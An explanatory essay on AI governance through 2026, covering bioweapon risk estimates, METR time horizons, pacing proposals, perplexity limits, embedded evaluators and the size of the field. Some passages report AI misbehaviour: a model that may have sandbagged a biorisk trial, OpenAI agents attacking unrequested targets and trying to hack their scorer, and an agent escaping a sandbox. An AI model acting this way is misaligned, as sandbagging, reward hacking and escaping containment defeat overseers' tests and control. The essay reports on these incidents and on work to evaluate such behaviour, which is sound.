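Righetti's 12,000 additional deaths a year (0.0085 × about 1.4 million) are an average over many years in which nothing happens and a few disastrous ones. GovAI's summary puts the cost at about $100 billion a year, or around $8 million per death. On these figures, a safeguard that halved the increase would be worth about $50 billion a year, enough to justify very thorough testing. Righetti also found that the damage would be higher if AI helped people discover new viruses, and much lower with good mitigations.

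In another GovAI project, biologists and forecasters predicted how better language models would affect the risk of an epidemic. The project found that models had already reached levels of ability that the experts hadn't expected until after 2030. A government that had relied on those experts' dates would have started preparing at least five years late.

But passing such a threshold doesn't show that Righetti's condition holds. His model depends on what graduates can do in a laboratory, which is much harder to measure than an AI's knowledge. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reviews the evidence stage by stage and finds that AI already gives people a lot of information and substantial help with design. There is only weak and inconsistent evidence that it helps them complete a whole attack. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Opus 4.6 appeared to help less than an earlier model. It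 may have detected the trial and given less help than it could, in which case the result is poor evidence of how much it would help real attackers.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that lone attackers are the best group to model. AI mainly gives them information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack practical skill. Organised groups can share skills and equipment, so the same information may be more useful to them. In the simplified calculation, a gain of two percentage points instead of ten, with no help in planning, raises the yearly risk only from 0.15% to 0.21%. Righetti's 1.0% is best treated as the result of a hypothetical scenario, and the most useful next experiment would measure how many people AI helps to do the laboratory work.

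Researchers are also trying to estimate risk from test results more systematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with the risk without AI. Experts then estimate how a given test score would change each factor, such as the number of attackers or the chance that a step in an attack succeeds. A computer repeatedly samples values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk. The distribution shows how uncertain the answer is, but the procedure can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

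### Whether companies and regulators used it

The best-known company decisions on biological risk came before Righetti's report, so they can't have depended on the December figures. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July.

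These cases are still good evidence that threat models in general affect what companies do. Both companies had written down in advance which biological abilities would require stronger protection, then tested their models for those abilities. No AI-assisted epidemic had happened, so the companies weren't responding to one. A sceptic could reply that the companies set their own thresholds and could have chosen ones that were easy to meet.

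Regulators have also adopted the method. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to modeling and estimating severe risks, including those from biological weapons. In 2025, AI companies writing safety policies and governments writing rules asked GovAI's researchers for advice more often than before. That gives work like Righetti's a way to reach decision-makers, but nobody has shown that his estimate changed a particular safeguard or rule. Convincing evidence would be a company tightening a safeguard because the expected deaths were higher than it had assumed.

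### Measuring the pace of progress

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve affect every other governance plan, because they determine how much time there is to carry it out. The most influential measure is METR's "time horizon". For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and researchers record how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The researchers fit a curve to the results:

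P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, k is how sharply success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so the horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon describes task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

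In January, METR (2026) calculated that time horizons had been doubling about every 196 days, or growing 3.6-fold a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law for models that can do a day's work, then at the slower rate models will be able to do 13 days' work when the law takes effect, and at the faster rate about 100.

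The trend has surprised people who study it professionally. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to that forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so it doesn't show that she was originally right. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

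Critics have found problems with the measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time was much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

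Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raised a larger objection by comparing extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself had found that agents do worse on messy tasks than on tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

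Even so, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which at November's rate would take AI 18 months, barely enough time to pass a law. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, governments will have considerably longer to act. They should care less about the exact horizon than about whether AI is improving as fast at real work as it is on tests.

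The measure's influence on opinion is easier to see than its influence on law. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an engineer at Google DeepMind called the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Researchers, engineers and business people share it constantly. The graph may have made officials more willing to listen to proposals for slowing AI down, but its effect would be very hard to separate from that of using AI products.

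### The proposals to slow down

Several AI companies' leaders began to make such proposals in the second half of 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. This was a considerable change for Anthropic's chief executive. Ball (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei considered a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause premature. In Amodei's view, models were so weak then that studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria.

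Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, including at Anthropic, and progress had become much faster since roughly the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was scoring them. Researchers had warned of both for years. But Amodei could see the acceleration inside his own company, so public forecasts may have told him little he didn't already know.

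Events played a larger part at OpenAI. In September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company described the pause as having "a real competitive cost". Employees had also been applying pressure. In July more than 1,100 people, including OpenAI staff, had signed the letter asking governments to help pace AI.

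By contrast, no incident preceded Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and protection against model theft first. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

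Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the next model benefits from those improvements when training starts.

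The same model gave better results for a "waiting period", during which a company can't use a much more capable new AI model to help build the next one. Anthropic had agreed to try 14 days. The project estimated that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the takeoff, it would delay the point when AI can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and the point when AI can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

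In the model, a two-week delay does more than a six-week one because the two-week wait applies to every new AI model and slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Someone choosing by intuition would probably expect the opposite, so this is a clear example of how a forecast could improve a decision. The estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the company applies the wait even to small improvements.

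The two-to-three-day estimate also counts only one benefit, the delay in dangerous capabilities. Six weeks could be enough to fix a security weakness that would otherwise let a foreign government steal the model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. One LessWrong reader pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, which the estimate leaves out.

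Scientific American reported that sceptics could see Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI as a business strategy, a way to attract regulation of frontier AI while still racing to develop it. The six-week delay is weak evidence against this. It gives rivals time to catch up, but a delay that short is also a fairly easy way to appear responsible.

The forecast doesn't determine how far governance should go. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on using AI to improve itself, and measures to pace development. Amodei thought that the right choices could make the risks very small, and that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland replied that learning to align superintelligent AI with confidence would probably take many years. The American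 lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted an immediate pause and then an attempt to negotiate with China.

Amodei's plan would also affect existing thresholds. A federal law could override state laws such as SB 53, and some politicians want one that does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that any federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

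### Choosing what to limit

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that society limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. This proposal is closer to a training ceiling than anything in the AI Act or SB 53 is.

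They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity is another way to express the loss that Kaplan had studied in 2020. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, on average. Its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is e^1.39 ≈ 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A better model, which gives the correct token a probability of one in three, has a perplexity of 3.

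Such a limit would have an advantage over a threshold set at a fixed number of operations, which becomes weaker each year as developers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. Perplexity would reflect those improvements because it measures the resulting model. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR, called it a natural measure for this purpose.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in reply. He considered loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, and so misses much of what makes them capable. Companies could easily game it. A limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which wouldn't count towards the limit.

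OpenAI's history supports the first objection. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of the company's progress over the following two and a half years. That progress included its reasoning models, which also weakened the case for compute thresholds.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a loss per token of 1.2 and a perplexity of about 3.3, while one that splits it into 200 has a loss per token of 1.5 and a perplexity of about 4.5. Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character, but companies also train on different data, and a model will do better on text that resembles its training data.

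Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing different figures, including how much of a company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures track the danger that worries Kaplan, AI improving itself without human oversight, more directly. They are probably harder for an outsider to check than a loss on an agreed set of texts. A regulator could use perplexity as an early warning and the other measures to decide how to respond.

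Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. A measure that took years of research to develop is available, but much of the policy around it is missing.

### What was ready when the windows opened

Some of the best evidence that prepared ideas affect policy comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take precautions against catastrophe. One of his objections was that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53,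 a less strict bill that he signed that September, included all three.

The experts' work probably explains more of the change than events do, since nothing on the scale of ChatGPT's release happened between the veto and the new law. It doesn't explain everything, because legislators had also learned from the veto what the governor would reject, and AI companies found SB 53 easier to accept. The law kept a computing threshold despite Newsom's earlier objection, perhaps because nobody had a better measure ready.

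The different responses to ChatGPT in Europe and the United States also suggest that, in this case, having a bill in progress mattered at least as much as having a good idea. ChatGPT reached both places at about the same time. The EU was already negotiating a large AI law, so its legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to it. Congress had nothing comparable under way, and Biden used an executive order, which his successor could revoke on his first day in office.

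Preparation isn't enough when an idea goes further than politicians will accept. The pause letter and proposals to license frontier developers were available in the spring of 2023, while the policy window was wide open, but neither led to a law in Washington. Perplexity limits, by contrast, reached the top of OpenAI's agenda within days of Pachocki's proposal, although very little had been published on how to enforce them.

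Credit for a good law is hard to divide between the research behind it and the policy window that allowed it to pass. Suppose a window has a 20% chance of opening in a given year. If research has already produced a good proposal, politicians adopt it half the time. If not, they come up with something equally good 10% of the time. The chance of a good law is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% with the proposal and 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% without it. The research adds eight percentage points, all of which depend on the window opening.

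The rival explanations are therefore compatible, but they lead to different advice. If windows were rare and politicians hardly ever used prepared ideas, researchers would do better to try to change public opinion. The three cases suggest that officials do use prepared ideas, particularly measures and methods such as counting operations, testing for biological abilities and delaying new models. Officials have been much less willing to adopt a researcher's view of how far AI should go.

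Another policy window was open at the end of 2026. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leading companies had promised to develop common safety standards, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits of some kind. The AI Futures Project had been writing about waiting periods before Amodei endorsed them, so people had already estimated their effects and debated their length. Nobody had done the same for a perplexity limit. If the window closes before somebody works out where to set the first limit and who would check it, the companies will have agreed to a limit only in principle.

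## Who does the work, and whether "longtermist" still describes them

Somebody still has to work out where to set a perplexity limit and who would check it. In 2017, a handful of researchers in Oxford would probably have done this. By December 2026, a government institute, a non-profit evaluator, a group of lawyers or a company's policy staff could do it. Many people in those places have no particular view about the far future, so "longtermist AI governance" is an odd name for their work.

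### Who does what

Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which has given away more than $4 billion across all causes with Coefficient's help. Other donors added over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy are smaller funders of AI governance. These funders all do both strategy and governance, because they have to decide which goals deserve money and then pay people to pursue them.

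Research institutes also do both, in varying proportions. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice its 2024 spending. Its threat modelling team does strategy research, while other researchers advise companies on their safety policies and American officials on how to measure AI's effect on jobs. CSET in Washington mostly develops and promotes policies, though Clarke counted its work on the chip supply chain as strategy.

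The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the older institutes, closed in April 2024. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring or raising money since 2020, and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. Another, the Legal Priorities Project, where Maas worked, is now the Institute for Law & AI. Its old name referred to research on which legal problems matter most, especially for the long-term future, while the new one gives only the subject. The institute's work on laws and legal powers is mainly governance.

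Forecasting groups come closest to doing pure strategy research. Epoch AI collects data on computing power, costs and abilities, and the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios. But since publishing "Plan A" in July, the AI Futures Project has also had its own plan to promote, so it now does some governance work.

Advocacy groups try to change laws and public opinion. The Future of Life Institute lobbies in the United States and Europe and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. PauseAI holds protests. MIRI, which spent most of its history on the mathematics of alignment, turned to advocacy and policy in 2024. This is governance work, but each group first had to answer a strategic question, because asking for a pause makes sense only if slower progress is safer.

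Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models and examine companies' safety claims. They are doing governance when they check whether a company has kept a commitment, but they also produce evidence for strategy when they measure how fast AI is improving, as METR does with its time horizons.

The policy teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do some of both, and their employers have a large stake in what they conclude. In 2023 Anthropic's policy staff already supported outside audits and a rule requiring developers to register large training runs with regulators in advance. OpenAI's policy staff wanted an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These positions may well be sincere, but a company is unlikely to keep paying staff to promote a goal that would ruin it.

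Government bodies mostly do governance, because politicians have already chosen their goals for them. The European AI Office supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. Both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025, when the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute also does a lot of research that strategists use, such as studying whether people can still monitor what AI agents are doing.

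### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest group of workers doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because its members are employed by one organisation but work inside another. Evaluators used to test models from outside, often shortly before release, but by early 2026 they could see more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers.

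Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic.

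Three weeks later, METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The spring report, however, had few redactions that affected its conclusions. Closer access probably leads to more redaction, because evaluators see more that a company wants to keep secret.

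Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. The redactions still prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning. Outsiders can at least see where the gaps are, because METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

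OpenAI's programme is more limited. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each with a separate task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. The team will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while staff were using the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

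METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that looked a lot like contract work.

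The conditions are unusually easy to compare because the assessors have published many of them. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

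Apollo's staff face a different restriction. They can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo's staff can report the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Talking to employees matters because they can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce has already agreed to plan a fuller assessment for early 2027.

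Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her point holds for both programmes. If six people reach a conclusion from documents that nobody else can see, another team can't repeat their work, however honest and skilled the six are.

Embedded evaluation also affects who can do strategy research. How much AI speeds up AI research is one of the most important facts for deciding whether to slow down, and NPR reports that METR's findings at Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation. A few companies hold most of the evidence. A researcher at an independent institute can still argue about how governments should respond to METR's conclusion, but has to take much of it on trust.

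### How many people

In January 2022 Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked in AI governance because of its very long-term effects. Stephen McAleese, who has estimated the size of the AI safety field, put non-technical work at about 100 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one full-time person) that year. In September 2025 he counted 489 at 45 organisations. Clarke's and McAleese's figures cover different people, so the difference between 60 and 489 does not show an eightfold increase.

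| Count | Number | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke, January 2022 | About 60 people | People working on AI governance out of concern for the very long term |
| McAleese, 2022 | About 100 FTE | People doing non-technical AI safety work |
| McAleese, September 2025 | 489 FTE | Staff at 45 listed organisations doing non-technical AI safety work, whatever their motive |

Even McAleese's two counts aren't directly comparable. In 2022 he put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a broad research centre in Cambridge, at five people, a deliberately cautious figure because many of its 21 research fellows also worked elsewhere. In 2025 he put it at 25. A staff member objected that perhaps a quarter of those, or about six, worked on questions specific to transformative AI. On that estimate, the number of people at the centre working on such questions had barely grown, but the centre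 accounted for 20 of the full-time equivalents added between the two counts.

The total also depends on what counts as the field. The British, American and European government bodies make up 85 of the 489 FTE. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work mostly on AI's present effects on society, make up 30. Without these five organisations, and with Leverhulme counted as six FTE, the total falls to 355. A count of the people available to write and enforce rules should include the government staff, but an update of Clarke's guess should leave most of them out.

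Other errors make the count too low. McAleese's original list included Google DeepMind but not OpenAI or Anthropic. After a reader objected, he agreed to add more companies, and the list now includes OpenAI's governance team but not Anthropic's. Several readers thought he had missed dozens of organisations, particularly Chinese research institutes and university programmes on "responsible AI". One reader, who worked on technical safety at a university, pointed out that many people do relevant research without using the label "AI safety" or belonging to an organisation that does. That reader expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

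Similar problems arise within a single organisation. McAleese's figure for GovAI is 40, which matches the total staff GovAI reported at the end of the year. But that total includes visiting scholars and people who run the office, recruit staff and organise events. The research team had 17 members.

The field has almost certainly grown despite all this. Twenty of the 45 organisations on the 2025 list date from 2023 or later, and they account for 195 FTE that can't be explained by a more generous count of older organisations. Some of these staff probably moved from older groups, and MIRI appears as new only because it switched from technical research to advocacy, so 195 is a rough guide to the growth, which could be smaller. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar also rose from 45 to more than 300 in about three years, though anyone can easily add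 the term to their profile.

The closest thing to a count for 2026 is a rough estimate of safety staff at AI companies by Olson (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that they "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". That suggests a few hundred people, but many are engineers, so the estimate covers a different group from McAleese's series and can't extend it. GovAI expected six new colleagues in January 2026 and planned to enlarge its research team by 25–50% during the year. If other institutes grew as quickly, a new count by McAleese's method would be well above 489, but GovAI may not be typical.

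### Where they work

Clarke also divided the field by place, into the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China. All five still matter, but the work in each has changed.

In 2022 the Bay Area had Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and most of the groups working on alignment. Clarke thought people there were more likely to see misaligned AI as the main danger, whereas people in Britain worried about a wider range of dangers. The contrast is weaker now. Apollo Research, which specialises in misaligned AI, started in London, and its staff now work inside a company in San Francisco. Embedded evaluation has made the Bay Area more important for governance, because evaluators have to be where the companies keep their models.

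Washington had CSET and the federal government, and has since gained many more people whose job is to inform officials about AI, including Horizon's fellows and GovAI's new Washington cohorts. GovAI also adapted its research to American policymakers' questions. In 2025 its researchers studied whether data centres cost less to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, and found that the total costs were similar.

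Britain has changed the most. Oxford was the field's intellectual centre in 2022, but the Future of Humanity Institute has since closed and GovAI moved to London in April 2025. The AI Security Institute is also in London, and GovAI has lent staff to the British technology ministry. The move brought people closer to civil servants and further from philosophers. That suits a field that now has laws to implement, though it may leave fewer people with time to question basic assumptions.

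When Clarke wrote, the EU's AI Act was a draft that he expected to pass within a few years. It is now law, and the European AI Office is the largest entry on McAleese's list, with 50 full-time-equivalent staff. Paris has also become a small centre for advocacy and risk assessment, with CeSIA and SaferAI.

Clarke listed China without naming anyone who worked there. McAleese's list has four Chinese organisations with 35 full-time-equivalent staff between them, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in 2024, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025. This is probably a serious undercount, because he looked mainly for groups that describe their work as AI safety, using a web search and an AI research tool. A plan that depends on Chinese cooperation needs a much better list of who in China could help carry it out.

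### Whether the label fits

One of the first commenters on Clarke's map wrote in 2022 that many of the organisations on it weren't longtermist. The commenter thought that very few people at CSET or The Future Society, a policy group, approached AI with the far future in mind, and that OpenAI and DeepMind had relatively more, but not a majority. The commenter gave the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's AI team as examples of organisations where most or all staff were longtermists or worried about existential risk.

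The Future of Humanity Institute no longer exists, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, describes its work differently. In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that AI was part of Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated portfolio". Coefficient Giving's 2025 announcement doesn't use the word "longtermism". It argues that the market invests too little in safety because companies benefit quickly from more capable AI, while the risks are uncertain and fall mostly on other people. Someone who cares only about the next twenty years could accept that argument.

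This is weak evidence that anyone's motives have changed. The announcement was partly an invitation to new donors, most of whom have probably never heard of longtermism, so it made sense to leave the word out. But the announcement does show that the organisation can now justify its AI grants without longtermism.

Reducing extinction risk can be justified without appealing to future generations, mainly because extinction would kill everyone alive. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and reduces the chance of human extinction in the next few years by a tenth of a percentage point. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, it saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. That is excellent value by the standards of almost any government.

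Public opinion also suggests that concern about AI extends well beyond longtermists. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of surveys, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Muehlhauser estimated in 2021 that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermists. He started from about 6,500 active members of the effective altruism movement, 40% of whom had put the long-term future first in a survey, which gives about 2,600. The two figures measure different things, since being concerned about a problem is much less demanding than devoting a career to it. Still, a voter or a senator could want AI companies to be careful for reasons that have nothing to do with longtermism.

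A related distinction, between "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues, has caused similar confusion. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that it combines four separate questions about what researchers choose to study:

- **Capabilities:** whether they study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether they study immediate effects or effects far in the future.
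- **Certainty:** whether they study problems that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether they study effects of every size or concentrate on the very largest.

How soon an AI risk arises doesn't determine how long its effects last, or how extreme or uncertain it is. A government that uses today's facial recognition to suppress opposition could entrench itself for generations. Righetti's model of AI-assisted epidemics concerns an extreme and uncertain harm that could happen within a few years. Calling either risk "near-term" or "long-term" leaves out most of this information.

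Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument isn't a reason to drop the term "longtermist", however, because none of the four questions is about motive. Someone might study facial recognition for the sake of people in the year 3000, or superintelligence for the sake of their own children. The argument does show that nobody can tell from researchers' choice of subject whether they are longtermists. That is a problem for headcounts like Clarke's, which depend on knowing why people do their work.

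Maas avoided the problem in 2023 by using the term "advanced AI governance" and ignoring motive. In *Advanced AI governance*, research belongs to the field if it helps answer any of the field's questions, whatever the author's moral or political outlook and whether or not the author uses terms such as "transformative AI". The review can therefore include work by a historian of nuclear arms control who has never thought about AI. This is a good rule for finding useful evidence but would be a poor one for counting the people in the field, because almost any scholar of technology, law or war might have something useful to say.

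### The case for keeping it

The word "longtermist" is still useful where longtermists and other people would make different choices, mainly when safety requires large sacrifices. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year halt to AI development delays medical advances that would have saved 3 million lives a year, or 30 million in total. If only people alive today count, the halt has to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points, to be worthwhile.

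If a halt reduces the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, it saves 16 million lives in expectation but loses 30 million. Someone who counts only people alive today should oppose it, while a longtermist could reasonably support it for the sake of people who might live later. If it reduces the chance by 2 points, it saves 160 million lives in expectation, and both should support it. MIRI thinks the danger is far greater than that, so someone who shares its view of the facts can want a halt without being a longtermist. The moral disagreement matters most to people who think the risk is small but not negligible.

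Longtermists also work on outcomes that may not kill anyone now alive. The Center on Long-Term Risk in London studies "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. For example, advanced AI systems with conflicting goals might carry out threats against each other, or people might create vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer and mistreat them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate, works on some of the same problems. The Legal Priorities Project's research agenda also included s-risks, but a commenter on Clarke's map thought s-risks were poorly integrated into the rest of the field, partly because they are even further from policymakers' concerns than extinction is.

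Other researchers study how early decisions about AI could set the course of the future. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, works on how society should prepare for very rapid AI progress, including the danger that a few people use AI to take power permanently. Formation Research works on "lock-in", in which particular values or rulers become almost impossible to change.

Very few people do this work. McAleese's 2025 lists include 5 FTE at the Center on Long-Term Risk, 8 at Forethought and 2 at Formation Research. These 15 are a little over 1% of the roughly 1,100 in technical and non-technical work combined. The true share is higher, because researchers elsewhere spend some of their time on this work too. But it is hard to find a large organisation without longtermist roots that makes these questions a priority.

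Part of this work could be justified without longtermism. A permanent dictatorship would be terrible for people alive today, and digital minds that can suffer, if they are possible, may exist within a few decades. Work is harder to justify without longtermism when it concerns harm that would begin centuries from now, or how good a surviving civilisation will be.

Honesty is another reason to keep the word "longtermist". When the Washington Examiner wrote about Horizon's fellows in Congress, much of its complaint was that a funder with an unusual philosophy was paying for people who worked on policy. An organisation that chooses projects for their effects over thousands of years should tell officials so, even if it could also justify them on other grounds. Its critics will have a stronger argument if it stops using the word while still acting on that motive.

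For these reasons "longtermist" is best kept for people and grants whose choices depend on the far future. The 15 or so people studying s-risks and lock-in need the label, because a funder who counted only people alive today would have much less reason to pay them. An official who enforces the AI Act in Brussels doesn't need it, and neither does an evaluator reading training records at OpenAI.
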